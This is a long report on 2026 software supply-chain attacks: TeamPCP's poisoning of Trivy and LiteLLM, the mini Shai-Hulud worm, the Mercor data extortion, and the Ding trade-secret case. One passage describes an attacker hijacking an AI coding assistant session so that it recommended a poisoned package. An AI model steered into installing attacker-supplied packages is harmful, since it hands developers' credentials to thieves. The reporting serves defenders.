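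Machines running LiteLLM often contain other credentials besides the providers' keys that every gateway holds. Researchers at the security firm Sonatype, quoted in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*, pointed out that an attacker who compromises such a package can collect keys without breaking into the systems those keys open. Google Threat Intelligence Group said that an intruder who reaches a company's AI systems could also use the company's own models and tools to find sensitive information and copy it out.

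TeamPCP's other targets suggest that it wanted all kinds of credentials, not just AI keys. Before LiteLLM, it poisoned Trivy, which scans software for known security flaws, and KICS, a tool from the security company Checkmarx that checks cloud configurations. Kiran Raj, a researcher at Endor Labs, told ITPro that the pattern was deliberate, because all of these tools run in places likely to contain valuable secrets.

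### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

Software companies usually publish new versions through an automated build pipeline, often called CI/CD, which tests each change, scans it for flaws and releases it. The pipeline needs credentials for every place it publishes to, and a tool that runs inside it may be able to read them all. Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua Security, runs in thousands of these pipelines.

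In late February TeamPCP exploited a misconfigured automated workflow in Trivy's GitHub project and stole a service account's token, according to *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (Otto, 2026). This is the least certain step in the chain. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (ramimac.me, 2026), a tracker kept by Rami McCarthy of the security firm Wiz, attributes the theft to the GitHub account MegaGame10418. Many reports had blamed hackerbot-claw, an automated program that was probing GitHub projects for weaknesses, but Aqua found that the bot's behaviour did not match.

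Aqua responded to the theft within days, disclosing the incident on March 1 and replacing its credentials. But the changeover took a few days, and Aqua did not cancel all the old credentials at the same time. It told Help Net Security that the attacker could have used a token that still worked to copy the new credentials as Aqua issued them.

The intruder came back on March 19. At 17:43 UTC, according to OpenSourceMalware's *TeamPCP supply chain campaign*, they used the service account to label a malicious version of Trivy as a new release. Aqua's pipeline then built and distributed it automatically. According to the tracker on ramimac.me, the malicious code never entered the main copy of Trivy's source, so a developer who read that copy would have found nothing wrong.

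The attacker also tampered with a companion tool that runs Trivy inside GitHub's build system. Developers choose a version of such a tool by its label, and whoever controls the project can move a label to different code. The attacker moved 76 of the tool's 77 labels to malicious code, so pipelines that had used the same version for months got the attacker's code on their next run. Only pipelines that specified the exact code by its cryptographic fingerprint were safe from this attack. On March 23 the group compromised Checkmarx's tools, and on March 24 it reached LiteLLM.

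*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explains how the compromise happened. LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy as a security check but did not pin it to a fixed version, so it picked up the poisoned one. All the steps of the pipeline shared one environment, which held the credentials for publishing LiteLLM as permanent secrets. The scanner could read them although it did not need them. If the security scan had run in a separate environment, or if the publishing credentials had expired after minutes, the poisoned Trivy would probably have found nothing it could use to publish LiteLLM.

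The attacker skipped LiteLLM's release process and uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI, the public library where Python programmers get packages. The first went up at 10:39 UTC. PyPI quarantined both after about 40 minutes, and they had been removed by 16:00. Callum McMahon, a research scientist at the company FutureSearch, had raised the alarm after one of the versions caused havoc on his computer.

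Dholakia and Jaff describe this chain as their current understanding, and LiteLLM hired Google's Mandiant unit to confirm it. The order of events supports their account, as does Endor Labs' finding that the malicious code appeared in the PyPI packages but not in LiteLLM's public source.

### What the code collected in 40 minutes

The malicious code searched the machine for credentials and sent them, encrypted, to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own but did not belong to the company. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists cloud credentials for Amazon, Google and Microsoft, database passwords, keys for logging in to remote servers, and tokens for Kubernetes, software that many companies use to manage groups of servers. The code also took environment variables, where developers commonly store API keys for AI models. ITPro adds cryptocurrency wallets to the list.

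Besides copying secrets, the malware tried to spread to every server in any Kubernetes cluster it found. It also installed a backdoor that checked for further programs to run, so the attackers could still have access after the package was removed. Version 1.82.7 ran the malware when a program loaded the infected part of LiteLLM, whereas 1.82.8 ran it whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one unrelated to AI.

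Even a 40-minute exposure could reach many systems, because machines do much of the installing. IoT Insider's *2500 organisations and 434000 CI/CD pipelines potentially exposed* explains that a build pipeline typically fetches the newest release each time it runs, unless a developer has fixed the version. At 95 million downloads a month, LiteLLM averages about 88,000 every 40 minutes. That figure covers all versions and includes repeat downloads, so the number of infected machines must be lower, but even a small fraction of it is a lot of pipelines. Many organisations also had LiteLLM without choosing it, because other packages, such as frameworks for building AI agents, install it as a component.

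LiteLLM told anyone who had installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 to treat every credential on the machine as stolen. Users of its hosted service were not affected, nor were customers who ran its ready-made server image, because that image pins the versions of its components. Exposure therefore had little to do with how much a user relied on LiteLLM. Mercor, a supplier of AI training data, linked a break-in of its own to the poisoned packages.

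### What happened to the stolen credentials

The tracker on ramimac.me summarises what Wiz saw the group do in its victims' cloud accounts. The attackers first used a standard tool for finding leaked secrets to test which stolen keys still worked. Within 24 hours they were listing the victim's users, servers, storage and databases. They then copied code repositories in bulk and extracted data from storage and from the services where companies keep other credentials.

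The same tracker describes one victim of the Trivy attack, investigated by Kudelski Security. The intruder searched all 29 of Amazon's cloud regions and scanned 24 storage areas, where the investigators found five unencrypted private keys. The stolen credentials would have allowed the intruder to create new accounts and keep access, but the intruder changed nothing. The victim had not switched on the logs that record when someone reads a stored file, so Kudelski could describe the search but could not establish what the intruder copied. Many other victims of the campaign probably cannot tell what was copied either.

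In *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026), an alert issued on July 2, the FBI tells victims to treat stolen credentials as a lasting risk, because criminals who work with the group are likely to use them long after the theft. If a company removed LiteLLM in March but kept its old database password, an intruder could still use that password months later.

### The worm called mini Shai-Hulud

TeamPCP was already using a worm, malicious software that spreads by itself, in March. According to Help Net Security and ITPro, its CanisterWorm spread a backdoor through npm, JavaScript's counterpart to PyPI. In May the group attacked several prominent packages with another worm, mini Shai-Hulud, named after one that infected more than 180 npm packages in September 2025. The original Shai-Hulud stole publishing credentials from developers' computers and used them to publish infected versions of their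 packages, which spread the worm to other developers.

TeamPCP copied the original worm and took over the name for its own version. Several news reports have also credited the group with the original, but Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security firm Aikido, says in Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026) that there is no sign of this and that the original authors remain unknown. McCarthy's tracker gives the same account.

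Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI hit by supply chain attack linked to malicious TanStack packages*, reports that the copy got into TanStack, a widely used set of tools for building websites, and published 84 malicious packages. The copy searched more than 100 places where developers keep credentials. The packages carried valid certificates of origin, which are meant to prove where and how a package was built. According to McCarthy, the attackers did not forge these certificates. They had taken control of the real build pipeline, which correctly certified that it had built the malicious code. TeamPCP also wrote some of its malware to interfere with AI tools, including coding assistants.

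OpenAI was among the victims. According to its *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), two employees' computers downloaded an infected TanStack package, and the attackers used those computers to reach some of the company's internal code repositories. OpenAI says the attackers took only a limited number of credentials and that it found no evidence of access to user data, production systems or intellectual property. It hired an outside forensics firm to help investigate, but the published findings are OpenAI's own.

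Some of those repositories contained the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its applications. Computers use the signature to check that an application comes from OpenAI, so a thief with the certificate could try to pass off malicious software as ChatGPT. OpenAI found no improperly signed software, but it replaced the certificates and told Mac users to update their applications by June 12, a month after the announcement. It did not cancel the old certificate immediately because that could have stopped legitimate copies from opening. In the meantime, it blocked new approvals under the old certificate so that Macs would refuse a fake by default.

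After an earlier incident involving Axios, another JavaScript package, OpenAI had begun rolling out settings that block packages published too recently. The two computers had not yet received these settings, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download.

The worm also infected packages from Mistral AI, a French developer of language models. Mistral's customers use its package to connect their programs to its models, so the poisoned copies put organisations that run AI deployments at risk, whether or not TeamPCP meant to target them. UiPath, which sells office automation software, also lost control of packages. GitHub became a victim when one of its developers installed a code extension infected with the group's malware. Krebs (2026) reports in *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* that TeamPCP claimed to have compromised at least 3,800 of GitHub's repositories, which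 the tracker on ramimac.me describes as internal.

The source code for a new version of the worm appeared online in May, and TeamPCP announced a contest to carry out the largest supply-chain attack with it, measured by downloads of the infected packages. The prize was $1,000 in Monero, a cryptocurrency that is hard to trace. The security firm Dataminr, quoted by Krebs, judged that the contest was really a way to find talent and buy access to hacked companies. TeamPCP dismissed the prize as a "participation trophy" and promised much more for anything good.

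The contest made later attacks harder to attribute, because anyone can now run one that looks like TeamPCP's. McCarthy keeps a separate list of campaigns that use similar methods but have no clear author. He has also rejected several attributions based on general resemblance. In one case, the overlap with TeamPCP was behaviour that thousands of unrelated malware campaigns share.

### How many organisations the group reached

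The widely quoted totals measure different things. Australian police and the FBI estimate the damage of the whole campaign, according to the press conference transcript in ramimac.me's *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026). The security firm CloudSEK counted only organisations exposed through LiteLLM. *Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Companies in Largest AI Infrastructure Breach* (Willing, 2026) reports CloudSEK's totals, and CPO Magazine's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Affects Over 2,500 Organizations* adds the volume of leaked secrets.

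| What the figure covers | Figure | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations hit by the whole campaign | More than 1,000, "potentially" | Australian police and FBI |
| Credentials stolen in the whole campaign | More than 500,000 | Australian police |
| Data stolen in the whole campaign | At least 300 gigabytes | Australian police |
| Organisations exposed through LiteLLM | More than 2,500, "potentially" | CloudSEK |
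| Build pipelines exposed through LiteLLM | About 434,000, "potentially" | CloudSEK |
| Secrets leaked through LiteLLM | 153 gigabytes | CPO Magazine |

The LiteLLM attack alone thus appears to have more victims than the campaign it belonged to, most likely because CloudSEK counted organisations that could have lost credentials, while the police estimated a minimum. Commander Graeme Marshall of the Australian Federal Police spoke of at least a thousand organisations and expected to identify more as his officers went through the seized data. Krebs writes that the attack harvested secrets from more than 2,500 organisations, a stronger claim than that they were "potentially exposed".

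The 434,000 pipelines can't all have downloaded a poisoned package, because that would be about five times as many downloads as LiteLLM normally gets in 40 minutes across all versions. Some pipelines may have got the package from a copy inside their own company, but the figure is more plausibly a count of everything that used LiteLLM at the exposed organisations, or everything the stolen credentials could access.

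The police estimate averages 500 stolen credentials per organisation. This is believable for pipelines that hold keys to many services, though such hauls usually include duplicates and expired keys. Police put the worldwide cleanup cost at hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of that would be labour, since organisations had to replace credentials and check systems whether or not anyone had used what was stolen.

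### Money, notoriety and a wiper

The best evidence of TeamPCP's motive is how it used what it stole. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, which draws on Mandiant's work for numerous victims, TeamPCP made money from the stolen credentials by partnering with ransomware and data-extortion gangs. The tracker on ramimac.me lists three of them, LAPSUS$, ShinyHunters and Vect, and dates the announcement of the Vect partnership to March 2026, the month of the LiteLLM attack. The FBI says the group also extorted victims directly, naming them on a leak site and threatening to release their data.

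This division of labour suits package poisoning, which produces keys to far more companies than a small group could rob on its own. The keys also lose value as victims replace them. For both reasons, it makes business sense to sell the keys quickly or share them with a gang that already negotiates ransoms. The contest, which offered to pay outsiders for access, is consistent with the same business.

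But the group also wanted attention, and sometimes took risks to get it. Krebs found that accounts linked to members of a chat server the group shared with other criminals taunted victims on X before the press had reported the break-ins. The attackers also hid enough songs in their malware and on their servers for McCarthy to compile a playlist. Publicity may help an extortionist, since a known name frightens victims into paying, but the songs earned the group nothing and the public boasting gave investigators more to work with.

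Help Net Security reported that Aikido's researchers found a wiper, a program that erases machines, in some of the malware. It ran when the infected computer or group of servers appeared to be in Iran. A wiper destroys data the group could have sold, so profit doesn't easily explain it, and aiming it at one country looks political.

McCarthy doubts that reading. He argues, drawing on an analysis by the security firm Antiy Labs, that the group deliberately mixed contradictory signs of nationality and politics into its code. The group targeted Iran and Israel in the same part of a program, used words from Russian folklore, and included a routine that decided at random whether to destroy things. The malware also stops if the computer is set to Russian, a common feature of criminal malware that people sometimes take as proof of Russian authorship. If McCarthy is right, the wiper was partly meant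 to confuse investigators, though it would have done the same damage to an Iranian victim.

Statements from people around the group don't amount to a political programme. A data seller called xpl0itrs, who claims to be a close friend of TeamPCP, described his outlook as "no like government, like money, like freedom". Krebs reports that one administrator of the shared chat server was a vocal member of an Australian neo-Nazi organisation, but nothing about the choice of Trivy, LiteLLM or TanStack as targets reflects those politics.

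Eriksen finds TeamPCP difficult to classify because he sees it as neither a state actor, nor organised crime, nor purely ideological. He adds that its members were not especially sophisticated but were dangerous because they quickly turned other people's published techniques into working attacks. The main motive for the campaign was money, as the group targeted tools that hold credentials and sold what it took from them. Much of the rest was done for notoriety, and the evidence for a political motive is weak.

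### The arrests in Australia

On August 26, 2026, police in Western Australia arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, after searches involving FBI agents. The older man faces six charges, all for computer offences. The younger man faces eight, including modifying data without authorisation, dealing with proceeds of crime worth $100,000 or more, and refusing an order to hand over device passwords, according to Martin (2026), in *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*. Police allege that both were "principal participants" and that the group paid them in cryptocurrency.

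If proved, the payments would be evidence of a financial motive, but the $100,000 is a threshold in the charge, not an estimate of what anyone earned. Maximum sentences on every count would add up to 82 years for the two men, although courts often let sentences run at the same time.

Private firms did much of the tracing. The Australian and American investigations began in April, after several threat intelligence companies had reported the group. Flare started from a GitHub alias and found an account on a site where researchers report security flaws for rewards. According to Otto, that profile led to a web address that had served as a control server for mini Shai-Hulud. Flare then used databases of stolen credentials to trace a password connected to a school email address to the suspect's personal accounts. One was a gaming profile with a cat picture that also appeared on one of TeamPCP's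 Telegram identities. Flare passed its findings to the police.

Accounts differ on who led TeamPCP. At the press conference, an FBI official called the 21-year-old the alleged leader, and Flare reached the same conclusion with high confidence. Marshall, asked directly, said only that police would allege both men were members. Austin Larsen of Google Threat Intelligence Group told Krebs that TeamPCP was "a peer community of individually-skilled actors" with one clear central figure. Krebs puts a security researcher who set up the chat server, rather than the 21-year-old, in that role. These accounts may be compatible if the 21-year-old ran TeamPCP itself and the researcher linked it to other gangs.

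Both men appeared in court in Perth on August 27. The court denied bail to one of them, and the next hearing was due on September 18, according to the Computer Crime Research Center's *Australian Police Arrest Two Alleged Members of TeamPCP Hacking Group* (2026). The charges are allegations. Police seized about 100 terabytes of data at one address, over 300 times what they estimate the group stole, and will need a long time to read it. The FBI said it was also investigating people in several other countries.

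### The second LiteLLM compromise, in October 2026

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after the March attack. It replaced its credentials and pinned many of its tools to specific versions. Its new pipeline ran different steps in isolated environments and published a clean version on March 30. Dholakia and Jaff also planned to wait before adopting any new version of an outside package. The FBI recommends that everyone do this and suggests waiting seven days. A one-hour delay would have kept out both March packages, provided that someone else had installed them first and noticed the problem.

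Attackers nevertheless compromised LiteLLM again in October. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported on October 23 that they had used stolen login tokens for GitHub's command-line tool to submit malicious packages and then approve them. The packages appeared on PyPI and on Docker, which many companies use to install ready-made server images. Customers who used the official image had been safe in March.

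The point of entry also differed. The March attackers stole a publishing credential from a pipeline whose steps were poorly isolated. Isolating those steps defends well against that kind of theft, but much less well against someone who has valid developer logins and can both propose and approve a release.

The choice of target alone is not enough to attribute the October attack to TeamPCP. Any credential thief would want the keys a gateway holds, the worm's code had been public since May, and police had charged two alleged members two months before the attack. Other members may well still be active, since the FBI is continuing its investigations. But after the arrests, Eriksen predicted that "there will be another TeamPCP", because the conditions that produced the first one had not changed. A second attack on LiteLLM is as consistent with a new group as with remaining members of the old one.

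## Extortion with stolen training data and models

Stolen access to a model has thousands of possible buyers, but the only buyer for stolen data may be the company it came from, and criminals can use extortion to sell it back. Mercor, one of the companies that the poisoned LiteLLM packages reached in March 2026, supplies training data to several competing AI laboratories, so criminals who stole its data could threaten to expose its customers' secrets as well as its own.

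### What a training-data supplier knows

Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023, recruits specialists to write and judge training material. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among Mercor's customers and describes specialists from medicine, law and literature. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) adds Google to the list of customers.

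Laboratories need this work after a model has learned from a vast amount of text. To improve a model's legal advice, for example, a laboratory describes the kind of task it has in mind, and lawyers recruited by the supplier write examples and grading criteria, such as whether an answer cites the right statute or notices a missed deadline. The model attempts the tasks, people or software grade the attempts, and further training makes the model more likely to give answers that score well.

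The supplier therefore learns what its client wants the model to do next and what the client counts as a good answer. If the supplier's workers also review the model's attempts, the supplier learns where the model still fails. A supplier with four large clients has this information about all four, and each would like to see what the others ordered. The supplier also vets and pays its workers, so it keeps their identity documents and payment details.

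The Next Web's suggestion that the thieves may have taken the "blueprints" of leading models is probably too strong, because a supplier would not normally hold a client's training code or model weights. A rival could learn from the supplier's files what a laboratory teaches its models, but much less about how the laboratory runs the training. The Next Web also considers methods a greater loss than datasets, since a competitor can replicate a dataset, but a thief saves the cost of replicating it. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) reports that Mercor says it handles more than $2 million a day in payments to its workers.

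### What Mercor confirmed and what Lapsus$ claimed

In early April 2026 Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected through LiteLLM. It said its security team had contained the incident and outside forensics experts were investigating, according to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM*. On June 25 Mercor (2026) announced that the investigation was complete. In a letter to its workers that day, *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), Mercor acknowledged that the incident had affected their personal information and offered them free credit monitoring. Mercor calls LiteLLM a code scanning tool in the letter, apparently confusing it with Trivy, the scanner through which TeamPCP reached LiteLLM.

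Lapsus$, an extortion gang known for tricking employees into giving up their logins, claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of data from Mercor. Samples on its leak site appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets, and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The Next Web reports that the gang also began auctioning the data on criminal forums, and that the claimed haul consisted of 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents.

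The parts add up to a little over four terabytes. Three terabytes divided among the 40,000 people affected, according to one lawsuit, is about 75 megabytes each, roughly the size of a short compressed video. This makes the claim plausible but doesn't confirm it. The Next Web writes that Mercor itself found four terabytes exposed, but it takes the detailed figures from the hackers and from court filings. The filings are not independent evidence either. *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by Hausfeld, a law firm suing Mercor, cites "public reporting" and other lawsuits for a theft of several terabytes. TechRepublic noted that Mercor had not validated the gang's figure as of early April.

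Nolan wrote that it was unclear how Lapsus$ got the data. The LiteLLM malware collected credentials, not terabytes of video, so someone almost certainly used stolen credentials to copy the files later. That could have been TeamPCP, which had recently begun working with Lapsus$, or Lapsus$ itself, using credentials from TeamPCP.

Nobody has publicly established whether the stolen data included the laboratories' task designs or grading criteria. According to the gang, recordings and identity documents made up almost three quarters of the data by volume, but grading criteria could easily be in the remainder because they fit in a small text file. Staff also discuss client projects in chat messages and support tickets, so the thieves could have learned a lot about a laboratory's plans without opening any datasets.

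### How Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic reacted

WIRED reported in early April that Meta had paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. A Meta spokesperson later confirmed the pause to the Wall Street Journal and said the company was investigating, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). OpenAI continued its current projects while it investigated whether the theft had exposed its proprietary training data. Anthropic had made no public comment by April 4, although The Next Web listed it among the companies investigating. None of the labs is known to have published its findings.

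A client that pauses work with a breached supplier stops handing over more material but does not recover what was stolen. The pause can still badly hurt the supplier, and it hurt Mercor whether or not the company ever negotiated with Lapsus$. Extortionists can cite that damage when they threaten the next supplier.

### Data extortion as a business

Ransomware gangs traditionally encrypted a victim's files and charged for the key. Many now skip the encryption and extort victims with stolen data alone. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, names ShinyHunters and Cl0p among the groups willing to do this and gives four reasons for the shift. Companies have become better at restoring their systems from backups, security software more often interrupts attacks on individual computers, and criminals can now copy data faster. Fines, class actions and lasting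 damage to reputation also now put more pressure on victims than a few days offline.

A gang that has copied the data contacts the victim with a price and a deadline. If the victim refuses or stalls, the gang publishes samples to prove it has the files, then releases more in stages or offers the rest for sale. Staged releases keep the story in the news. In August 2026 someone leaked material from the video game Grand Theft Auto VI every day for a week, along with a manifesto and a novelty cryptocurrency. Kapko (2026) reports in *The GTA VI leaks are breaking the internet* that researchers recognised a familiar extortion method with an unusually large audience.

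Attacks on widely used software let gangs extort many companies at once. Nolan compares the LiteLLM attack with Cl0p's 2023 attack on MOVEit, a file-transfer tool, which breached hundreds of organisations and eventually affected nearly 100 million people. Extortion attempts from that campaign went on for months.

AI assets give an extortionist a stronger threat than many other kinds of data. A company that has spent a year refining a training method or a set of prompts loses its advantage once competitors can read them, whereas a retailer whose customer list leaks still has its customers, and much of the harm falls on the people listed. Publication can also destroy the company's legal rights, because the law protects a trade secret only while it stays secret. A gang that steals a supplier's data could also demand payment from each laboratory separately, though there is no public evidence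 that Lapsus$ did this.

The same assets go out of date quickly, however. At the rate AI techniques improved between 2012 and 2023, a stolen method may be unremarkable within two years. The gang therefore has to sell soon, and the victim can consider this when deciding whether to pay.

### The cases Mandiant handled in 2026

Mandiant worked on several extortion cases in the second quarter of 2026 in which attackers had taken proprietary models, source code and prompts. The victims were technology, healthcare and media companies in North America and Europe, SiliconANGLE reports.

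Attackers stole company data, drug research, AI research data and an in-house model from a healthcare organisation, then threatened to publish the material unless it paid a ransom, according to ITmedia's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている*. Specialised models are often far smaller than frontier models, which makes them much easier to copy out of a network unnoticed. If the stolen model was trained on patient records, publishing it might also expose some of those records, because models sometimes reproduce their training data.

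The other company generates media with AI. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, reports that attackers stole its source code, prompts, skills (packaged instructions that teach an AI agent a task), model scripts and credentials, and used them all for extortion. A company can replace its credentials in a day or two. The rest is much of what sets its product apart from others built on similar models, and a competitor with all of it could see how the parts fit together.

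Press accounts of the two cases don't name the victims or give ransom figures. They all draw on a single report that Google Threat Intelligence Group published in September, so they count as one source. The Mercor case adds some support from other sources, since contractors, clients and the company have spoken publicly about it.

Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes an attack on a company that sells online software. The attacker hijacked a developer's session with an AI coding assistant. The assistant recommended a package that the attacker had poisoned, and installing it gave the attacker the developer's GitHub tokens. A worm then spread through about 100 internal code repositories and copied out the source code of the company's product. Another employee later installed an infected package that the attacker had published under the company's name. Mandiant mentions no ransom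 demand, but an attacker could easily use source code stolen this way for extortion.

### Whether a competitor would buy

No competitor is known to have bought Mercor's data, and the other thefts described here have no known buyers either. This is fairly weak evidence that no sale took place, because a private sale would probably stay hidden until someone involved talked or a court ordered the buyer to hand over its records.

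A large laboratory would have good reasons to refuse to buy the stolen data. Buying from an extortion gang risks prosecution, and dozens of engineers might want to know where the new dataset came from. A model trained on the data might also reproduce passages that the original owner recognised. Companies in this industry do sue each other over trade secrets. Scale AI, another data supplier, has sued Mercor in a dispute unrelated to the hackers.

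A small company, or one beyond the reach of American courts, would run less risk in buying stolen training data, and it might not know the data was stolen. Chinese resellers of cheap model access already sell their customers' prompts and the models' answers as training data, and a broker could mix stolen examples into a similar collection.

An auction can also be a bluff aimed at the victim, because advertising the data makes the threat of a sale look real whether or not anyone bids. Serious bidders have reason to be cautious, since the gang might sell the same files again.

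Mistral's case suggests that leaked code can circulate for months. TeamPCP's worm infected Mistral's packages in May 2026, and some of the company's code leaked that month. In September, someone offered Mistral code for sale. Mistral denied a new breach, and the code closely resembled the May leak, according to Amir (2026), in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*. If it was the same code, Mistral had to answer questions about a second breach that never happened.

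### The people whose data Mercor held

Workers had no say in how Mercor responded to the gang. ClaimDepot's *Mercor Data Breach*, a page on a site that tracks legal claims, lists names, Social Security numbers, dates of birth, addresses, government identity documents, and medical and financial information among the affected data. Not everyone will have lost all of these. The lawsuits also list recordings of job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers.

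Credit monitoring helps against someone who opens a loan with a stolen Social Security number, but it does little against someone who uses an interview video to imitate a person's face and voice. People can't replace their face or voice like a password. ClaimDepot also warns workers about phishing messages that mention Mercor or the breach by name, which would look convincing to people expecting news of it.

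Lisa Gill of Hawaii filed a proposed class action in a federal court in California on April 1. She alleges that Mercor failed to maintain basic security and exposed more than 40,000 people. By April 23 Mercor faced at least seven such suits. According to PYMNTS, plaintiffs in some of them also allege that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the results with clients, used recorded interviews to train AI models, and trained clients' models on material that other companies may own. Mercor says it strongly disputes these "speculative claims" and complies with the law.

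Another suit also names LiteLLM and Delve AI, which it describes as Mercor's vendors. Bloomberg Law's *AI Talent Recruiter Mercor Hit With Suit Over March Data Breach* reports that the suit relies partly on an Illinois law requiring employers to get applicants' consent to analyse their video interviews with AI, and that it appears to be only the second federal case under that law. Some workers may be unable to sue in court because of their contracts with Mercor. ClaimsHero's *Mercor Data Breach Claim*, an advertisement by an Arizona law firm, invites them to bring individual claims under the arbitration provision in their worker agreement.

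Any payout may be years away and small for each person. In August 2026 a court approved a $117 million settlement over a 2023 attack that may have exposed 35.1 million Comcast customers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *The 10 Biggest Data Breach Settlements of 2026* (2026). That is about $3.30 a person before any legal fees. At that rate, 40,000 people would share about $133,000, less than Mercor says it pays its workers in two hours. Mercor's contractors could well get more, because the Comcast data included usernames and scrambled passwords, which are easier to replace than an identity document or a recording of someone's face.

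### What a ransom buys

A victim who pays usually gets a promise that the gang will delete the data and publish nothing. Gangs have some reason not to publish, since future victims won't pay if earlier ones got nothing for their money. Payment can therefore give a company time to replace credentials and warn its clients before strangers read the files.

The victim can't check the deletion, though. After Britain's National Crime Agency took over the systems of the ransomware gang LockBit in February 2024, it reported finding data from victims who had paid. A promise to delete is weaker still when one group steals the data and another runs the extortion. If TeamPCP stole the credentials and Lapsus$ ran the extortion, a payment to Lapsus$ would not bind TeamPCP, or anyone else who had used the same credentials.

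Paying also does not end the victim's legal duties. Mercor would have had to notify its workers whether or not it paid, and they could still have sued.

The value of the delay depends on the data. A prompt or a set of grading criteria might lose most of its usefulness within a year, so an AI company could rationally pay for a year's delay even if it doubts the gang's promise. Delay does less to protect a contractor's Social Security number, which will be as useful to a thief in ten years as it is now.

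## Linwei Ding and Google's AI trade secrets

A competitor can get an AI company's know-how by hiring an employee who already has it, or an employee can take it and become a competitor. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied thousands of pages of confidential documents while he was working for one Chinese start-up and founding another. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on 14 counts. In August the judge threw out half of them because prosecutors had not proved that Ding meant to help the Chinese government. The evidence of motive in *United States v. Ding* includes witness testimony and Ding's own presentations.

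### Copying through a notes application

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for the data centres that train and run its AI models. The job gave him legitimate access to confidential documents about the data centres' chips, machines and software. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he copied text from these documents into Apple Notes on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them over Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account.

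Google's data loss prevention system monitored and logged certain transfers into and out of its network. *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told* (Eslinger, 2026) reports a Google security manager's testimony that cutting and pasting had removed the information identifying Google as the author. Ding was therefore uploading new PDFs made from his own notes, with nothing connecting them to the originals.

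He also worked slowly. Prosecutors told the court that he transferred 1,255 documents, an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. That averages fewer than four documents a day over the 346 days between his first upload and his last. The actual pace varied, but a system that looks for unusually large transfers would probably have missed most of the uploads.

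Other totals differ because they measure different things or date from earlier in the investigation. The figure was more than 500 files in the first indictment and more than 1,000 in the second. After the verdict, the Justice Department cited more than two thousand pages, which may cover only the documents at issue in the trial. Prosecutors claimed that 105 documents, about one in twelve of those he took, contained trade secrets.

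Google's logs recorded the copying, but security staff found the uploads only when they searched Ding's network history in December 2023, 19 months after the first one. Regularly checking how much each employee sent to personal accounts over several months might have revealed them sooner.

### Chips, networks and the software that runs them

The indictment sorts the trade secrets into seven categories. Three concern Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the AI chips that Google designs, and cover their internal specifications, the machines that house them and the software that divides work among them. Two cover the machines and software that Google built around graphics processors bought from another company. Two concern the SmartNIC, a network card that handles communication tasks for a server's main processor. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) also listed specifications for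 the cluster management system, the software that assigns tasks to thousands of chips so that they work as one supercomputer.

None of the categories covers model weights. Unlike stolen weights, design documents are useful only to a company that can build something from them. Prosecution experts testified that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a system that had taken Google more than ten years (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026). Steve Novak, an engineer and the defence's expert, testified that nobody could replicate Google's technology from the documents, though he agreed that some of the information would be valuable to competitors (Miller, *Google supercomputing tech couldn't be copied using stolen docs, US jury hears*, 2026). A rival can save years by knowing which designs work but still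 need engineers, money and chips to build its own system, so both views may be right.

### Two start-ups and a double life

The dates of the copying and of Ding's business in China later decided half the case. These dates come from the 2025 indictment, except that of the December download, which comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

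| Date | Google's documents | Business in China |
|---|---|---|
| May 21, 2022 | First upload to his personal account | |
| June 13, 2022 | Uploads continue | First emails about a post at Rongshu |
| December 2022 | Uploads continue | Meets investors for Rongshu |
| May 2023 | Last upload to the first account, May 2 | Has founded Zhisuan by May 30 |
| November 2023 | | Pitches Zhisuan to investors in Beijing, November 24 |
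| December 2023 | Uploads more files to a second account, then downloads the earlier ones to his own computer | Applies to a government talent programme in Shanghai |

Rongshu, an early-stage company that planned to build software to speed up machine learning on graphics processors, offered Ding the job of chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and stock. The first emails about the offer came more than three weeks after he began copying, so the offer alone cannot explain why he started. But he had begun looking for work in China that May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

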